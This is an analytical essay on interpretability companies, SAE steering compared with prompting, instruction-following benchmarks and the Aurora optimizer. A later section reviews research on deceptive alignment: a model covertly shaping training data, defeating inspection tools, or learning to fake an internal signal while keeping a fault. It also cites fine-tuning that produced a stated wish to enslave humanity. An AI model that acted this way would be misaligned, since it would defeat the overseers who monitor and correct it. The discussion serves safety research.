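Wu and colleagues also steered differently, pushing at every token because the concept was supposed to appear in every answer. As they increased the strength, the model got worse at following the original request. Conditional steering avoids much of this problem, but it can't easily introduce an absent concept because nothing would trigger the steering.

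The choice of layer may matter for the same reason. Arad and colleagues found mostly input features in the first half of Gemma's layers and output features near the end. Tilde's SAEs for Llama, and the Gemma SAE in its code example, are all in the first half of their model's layers. Those layers would be a poor place to look for a feature that adds a concept. They could be reasonable for conditional suppression, which depends on recognising the behaviour in time, but nobody has tested this directly.

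AxBench is good evidence against using steering as a general replacement for prompting, but weak evidence about whether steering can fix a single behaviour that persists when the prompt already contains many instructions. Fine-tuning did well on AxBench with 72 examples, and Sieve didn't include it, so it might well have solved Benchify's problem too.

### Can current models follow long lists of instructions?

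If steering helps mainly when a prompt is overloaded, its future depends on how many instructions newer models can follow at once. Kutomanov's research review, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), describes a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. In another test, which used long instructions from real agent applications, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a test of tool use in which no model completed more than 20% of tasks while respecting every constraint.

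Scores that count only perfect answers can exaggerate the problem. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, and according to Kutomanov, almost no answer followed every rule once there were 80. But if a model follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all 80 in only 0.95⁸⁰, or about 2%, of answers. A company concerned about one particular rule needs to know how often the model breaks that rule.

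The best recent evidence comes from *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models on writing documents under as many as 80 constraints. *LIFT* separates constraints on one section, such as writing it in German, from constraints on the whole answer. A model's score is roughly the share of constraints it met.

| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole answer |
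|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The first column supports Marks's guess. Strong models handled dozens of local instructions, and adding constraints elsewhere in the document barely affected them. Each step up in density lowered GPT-5.5's score on a section by about 1.5% and the much smaller GPT-5 nano's by 5.5%.

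A ban on regular expressions applies to the whole answer, so the second column is the relevant one, and it doesn't support the claim. GPT-5 nano did as well there as GPT-5.5. The closed models did much worse on whole answers than on single sections, and the number of constraints doesn't explain the drop. However, the scores cover many kinds of constraint, so they don't show how often a strong model would ignore one simple ban. The model that graded some of the constraints also agreed only moderately with human graders (an F1 score of 0.73).

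Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal that comes closer to that question. When models had to do a second task at the same time, they followed formatting requirements 2 to 21% less often but obeyed prohibitions almost as well. As requirements accumulated, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. Pai's team had tried much the same remedy without success. The obvious next test is to give a current model Benchify's full prompt with the ban repeated at the end.

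Even where current models fail, customers can't steer GPT-5.5 or Claude unless the provider lets them. They can steer open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but those two had the highest scores in *LIFT* on constraints that cover the whole answer.

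## Why a company should do this work, and what it does for safety

Pai has published no known explanation of why he started a company to work on steering instead of doing it at a large lab. A lab might seem the more natural place, since the owners of the strongest closed models control access to their activations. In a position piece on interpretability, Tilde argues, according to Distill Intelligence's summary, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes new architectures and capabilities possible, but a lab could act on that reason just as well. Tilde adds in the company text on startups.gallery that "fascinating scientific and mathematical problems" drive the team, which could also pursue such problems at a university.

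### Who can study which models

Eric Ho, who runs Goodfire, has made a fuller argument for independence. According to *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with him, independent research across many labs' models and many kinds of data speeds up progress. As open-weight models spread, Ho expects demand for firms that can audit them, trace failures and edit their behaviour, for example by removing nationalist or ideological bias from a model trained abroad. A lab has little reason to offer that service for a competitor's model.

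Goodfire has shown that an outside company can do the engineering needed to steer a very large model. In February 2026 it described modifying a fast inference server to record activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Its engineers collected three billion activations overnight and could steer the model in the middle of its reasoning. This work removes one doubt about using steering in production, because Sieve ran on slower research software with models of at most eight billion parameters. It doesn't show that steering a trillion-parameter model works better than prompting it.

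The labs can study the internals of their own closed models and work directly with the teams that build them, while an outside firm would need an invitation to do either. Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and later traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku to study how the model plans and whether the reasoning it writes down matches what it computes. The interpretability team also works with Anthropic's safety researchers, and has a joint project on architectures with the people who do pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. So a finding can change how the company builds its next model.

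If harmful abilities appear first in closed models, the labs are best placed to find them because they have access to those models. Independent firms have the advantage once anyone can download a capable model and no single company is responsible for how people use it.

Universities lack access to closed models and have little computing power, but academic researchers ran many of the strictest tests of SAEs, including AxBench. They had no steering product to sell, which makes it easier to publish a disappointing result. Tilde Research's free software, *Activault*, helps make such research cheaper by storing activations in ordinary cloud storage. Tilde says this cuts costs by a factor of four to eight. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so at two bytes each, the activations for a billion tokens fill about eight terabytes per layer. Tilde used that many tokens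 for the SAEs in Sieve.

### What interpretability companies sell

Goodfire announced on 5 February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In the same month, it deprecated the SAE demo and programming interface that had let developers steer models themselves. The investment is therefore weak evidence about demand for feature steering, though it shows that investors expect some use of interpretability to become valuable.

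On the day of the announcement, Goodfire also published the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, in which it argues that AI is advancing far faster than anyone's understanding of it. The company calls its new approach intentional design, which means using interpretability to shape what a model learns instead of only adjusting the finished model. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire describe moving from SAEs to the geometric structure of a model's activations. They also discuss reducing hallucinations and predicting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire once offered a set of controls that any developer could try, but now seems to be offering its skill in studying and designing models.

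Scientific models may be a better market than chatbots. A language model's customers can always try another prompt, and prompting usually won on AxBench. But a model that predicts disease from biological data can't produce an English explanation of the patterns it has learned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that models have become much better at predicting DNA and protein data, but that people often can't understand the patterns behind the predictions. A company that could extract those patterns would be selling knowledge that customers couldn't get by prompting.

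Other startups still sell control over models. General Catalyst's job listing *Machine Learning Engineer* shows that CTGT was recruiting engineers to put feature extraction and control vectors (another name for steering directions) into production for business customers. Guide Labs instead trained its own language model, Steerling-8B, to be steerable from the start. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, the company argues that reverse-engineering finished models has produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer.

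Goodfire's trouble with duplicate features, and with features that had no effect when changed, supports that criticism somewhat. But Guide Labs' customers have to adopt a new and fairly small model, while Tilde's method in Sieve worked on a model that customers could already download.

### Tilde's move into model design

Tilde Research has changed how it describes its purpose. In an older job advert, it listed precise steering of a model's behaviour as part of its work. By November 2025, it was calling itself a lab for "mechanistic interpretability, new architectures, and pretraining science", with the aim of advancing "the frontier of intelligence", and the description no longer mentioned steering. However, Tilde's *ML Researcher (Internship and Full-time)* still presents interpretability as a tool for improving both performance and control.

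It is unclear whether Tilde still offers steering to customers. Simplify's profile of the company lists tools for controlling models in deployment, but the profile is undated and secondhand. The projects shown first on Tilde's GitHub page are for efficient model architectures and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs.

One line of this newer work concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Full attention compares each token with every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Tilde Research's *NSA* implements a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek that needs less computation. In Tilde's example settings, each token attends to 16 selected blocks of 16 tokens, a window of 32 recent tokens, and compressed summaries of the text. Tilde also studied how models use this kind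 of attention and, according to Distill Intelligence, found new attention patterns and hidden "attention sinks", tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little content.

MoMoE, another release, is software for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. According to the same secondhand listing, it increases throughput by up to 70% when running a model and up to 20% in training, and cuts memory use by up to 90%. These gains come from using the hardware better, so they aren't evidence about whether interpretability helps.

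### Aurora and the claim that understanding improves models

The best evidence for Tilde's position piece is *Aurora* (June 2026), in which Dewulf, Pai and colleagues traced a training problem to individual neurons and then designed an optimizer to fix it. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights at each step of training. Aurora improves on Muon, an optimizer that several developers of large language models use.

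Muon starts from M, a running average of recent gradients, which indicate how changing each weight would affect the model's error. Any such matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of M along each one. Muon discards the strengths and changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ, where η sets the step size. Every direction then counts equally, however strong it was in M.

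The trouble arises in the model's MLP layers, where each neuron has its own row of weights in the matrices that feed it. These matrices are tall, with more rows than columns. In Muon's update for a matrix with n columns, the squared lengths of the rows add up to n, but the rows don't have to share that total equally. Take an invented layer with four neurons and two columns. Both of these updates have the form that Muon requires:

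| | Uneven update | Squared length | Even update | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (½, ½) | ½ |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | (½, −½) | ½ |
| Neuron 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | (½, ½) | ½ |
| Neuron 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | (½, −½) | ½ |

With the uneven update, neurons 3 and 4 learn nothing in that step. Dewulf and colleagues found that this can reinforce itself, because a neuron that keeps getting small updates contributes less to the output, gets a weaker learning signal, and may eventually stop contributing. They found such dead neurons in their own models and in open-weight models that other developers trained with Muon, especially in the early layers. They found none in the small expert networks of mixture-of-experts models, which fits the explanation because those matrices are typically not tall.

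An earlier optimizer, NorMuon, rescales the rows to similar lengths. This rescues the neurons but moves the update away from UVᵀ, and closeness to UVᵀ affects how well a model trains. Dewulf and colleagues trained a model with 340 million parameters and got a validation loss of 2.607 with a rough approximation of UVᵀ and 2.577 with a nearly exact one. Aurora is designed to find an update that keeps Muon's form and has rows of equal length, like the even one in the table. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 9.1 points higher on MMLU when trained with Aurora than with Muon.

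That is a large gain, although 1.1 billion parameters is tiny compared with Kimi K2's trillion. It supports the idea that looking inside a network can reveal faults that don't show up in an overall score. But Aurora uses no SAE, labelled features or steering, so Pai's strongest recent result is evidence for interpretability in the broad sense and does little to support the original plan of selling control over features.

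### The safety aims of Pai's early papers

Pai's 2023 papers were more directly connected to safety. He is an equal-contribution author of both *FACADE* and *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, in which Carranza and colleagues argued for monitoring the rest of a model's development as well as its internal workings.

The team began with training data. Language models were already writing and filtering data for other models, and a capable model could deliberately change its behaviour through the data it chose. The team knew of no way to check such data for a hidden purpose. They saw a similar gap when one model trains another, or when developers edit facts stored in a model, such as who is the US president or world chess champion. Each edit looks harmless, but someone who picked the right combination might change the model's behaviour in ways nobody expected.

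The part closest to Tilde's later work concerns a model's internal processing. Carranza and colleagues proposed looking for anomalies in the activations within a layer, in how patterns change from layer to layer, and in circuits. They admitted that nobody knew how to define what was statistically normal at those levels. *FACADE* was an attempt to define it for circuits. Pai and colleagues hoped that a simple threshold could then block attacks automatically, if the system had seen enough training examples.

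Sieve tackled a much easier problem, since the unwanted behavior was already known and the model had no reason to hide its regular expressions. Carranza and colleagues describe interpretability as a contest in which a deceptive model tries to defeat the tools used to inspect it. Success with regular expressions can't show how well a tool would work against such a model.

The same concern applies to intentional design. If developers train a model until an internal signal looks right, the model may learn to produce the right signal while keeping the fault that the signal was supposed to reveal. They would then need a check that they had not used in training.

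### Whether customers' problems are good tests for safety

Even so, there is a good argument for starting with customers. Researchers who choose their own demonstrations can choose ones that work, but a customer arrives with a problem and will notice if it persists. The work on Sieve also required comparing SAEs with other methods, and the public discussion produced baselines that the comparison had missed. Such tests matter for safety because a tool that can't control harmless, visible behaviour is unlikely to control dangerous behaviour that is hidden.

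Some customers also want things that matter for safety. Amodei points out that companies avoid AI in high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they can't set firm limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. Better interpretability could help limit those errors. In mortgage lending, the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, which can prevent them from using an opaque model at all. A lender would pay for a reliable explanation, and presumably so would anyone worried about a more dangerous system. But the explanation has to be true, because a wrong feature label, which Goodfire's automatic method sometimes produced, would be worse in a loan decision than no label.

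In arguing for looking inside models, Ho warns about fine-tuning. Sequoia Capital cites an experiment in which training on insecure code led models to express a wish to enslave humanity. Developers who test only the task they trained for could miss such a change, and an audit of the model's internals might catch it. Customers therefore have a safety reason to consider steering, which doesn't change the model's weights. That reason is weaker for Benchify, because its training data would have been ordinary code without regular expressions rather than insecure code. Steering also has side effects, so it too needs testing beyond the target task.

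The main objection is that customers pay to solve their own problems. A company will pay to stop a model from writing bad tests because those tests hurt its own business. It has much less reason to pay for research on whether some future model is hiding a goal, since the harm would be rare and fall mostly on others. Tilde's ambition, according to Built In's company text, is "maximally safe and performant AI", but that leaves open what happens when a customer wants only performance.

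Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had earlier cut back its basic SAE research, offers a way to keep the practical test without letting customers choose the problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team proposes working directly on problems that must be solved for artificial general intelligence to go well. Researchers would choose problems that suit their skills and measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem and can be tested now. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after publication, Nanda presents this as a move away from the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models.

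Pai and Nanda agree that researchers should demonstrate the value of interpretability on measurable tasks, but they choose the tasks differently. A proxy task is useful only if progress on it predicts progress on the danger it represents. Keeping an agent from breaking one rule in a long prompt, which is close to what Sieve does, might be a fair proxy for some kinds of misbehaviour, but it is a poor proxy for detecting deception. Nanda's team urges both industry and academia to take its approach, so a startup could do so if its investors accepted tasks that no customer had asked for.

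Another objection is that understanding models can make them more capable faster than it makes them safer. Pai's own work includes an example, the Aurora optimizer. Tilde released the code, and a better optimizer is just as useful to developers who do no safety research. Goodfire has written that the question is whether the tools for building understandable AI will arrive before people widely deploy superintelligent models. If timing matters that much, every improvement in training efficiency shortens the time available, and interpretability companies have to make up for the lost time with progress on safety.

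Outsiders don't always draw this distinction. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Hardware / Kernel Engineer* advertises a job at Tilde writing fast GPU code to speed up frontier AI research, and the board files it under "AI safety & policy". The job's immediate product is faster training and inference, though it could help safety indirectly by making interpretability experiments cheaper or giving a safety-minded company more influence.

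Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the central method can work at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), they argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that people can't reduce a network's behaviour to a short account of how its small parts interact. They think years of effort have produced little of practical use, and count DeepMind's retreat from SAEs as further evidence. They would rather study models from the top down, finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and using them to monitor or control the model.

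A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, recommends judging such criticisms claim by claim instead of dismissing the whole field. That helps here because the criticism applies to some of Pai's projects more than others. It is most damaging to *FACADE*, which depended on finding meaningful circuits throughout a network. Most of it does not apply to Aurora, because Dewulf and colleagues explained one specific fault and never needed a full account of the model. It applies only partly to steering. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour controlling models through their internal representations, and the contrastive steering that Sieve used as a baseline belongs to that top-down tradition. They would object to using a sparse autoencoder to find the direction, and on that point Sieve and AxBench gave opposite results.
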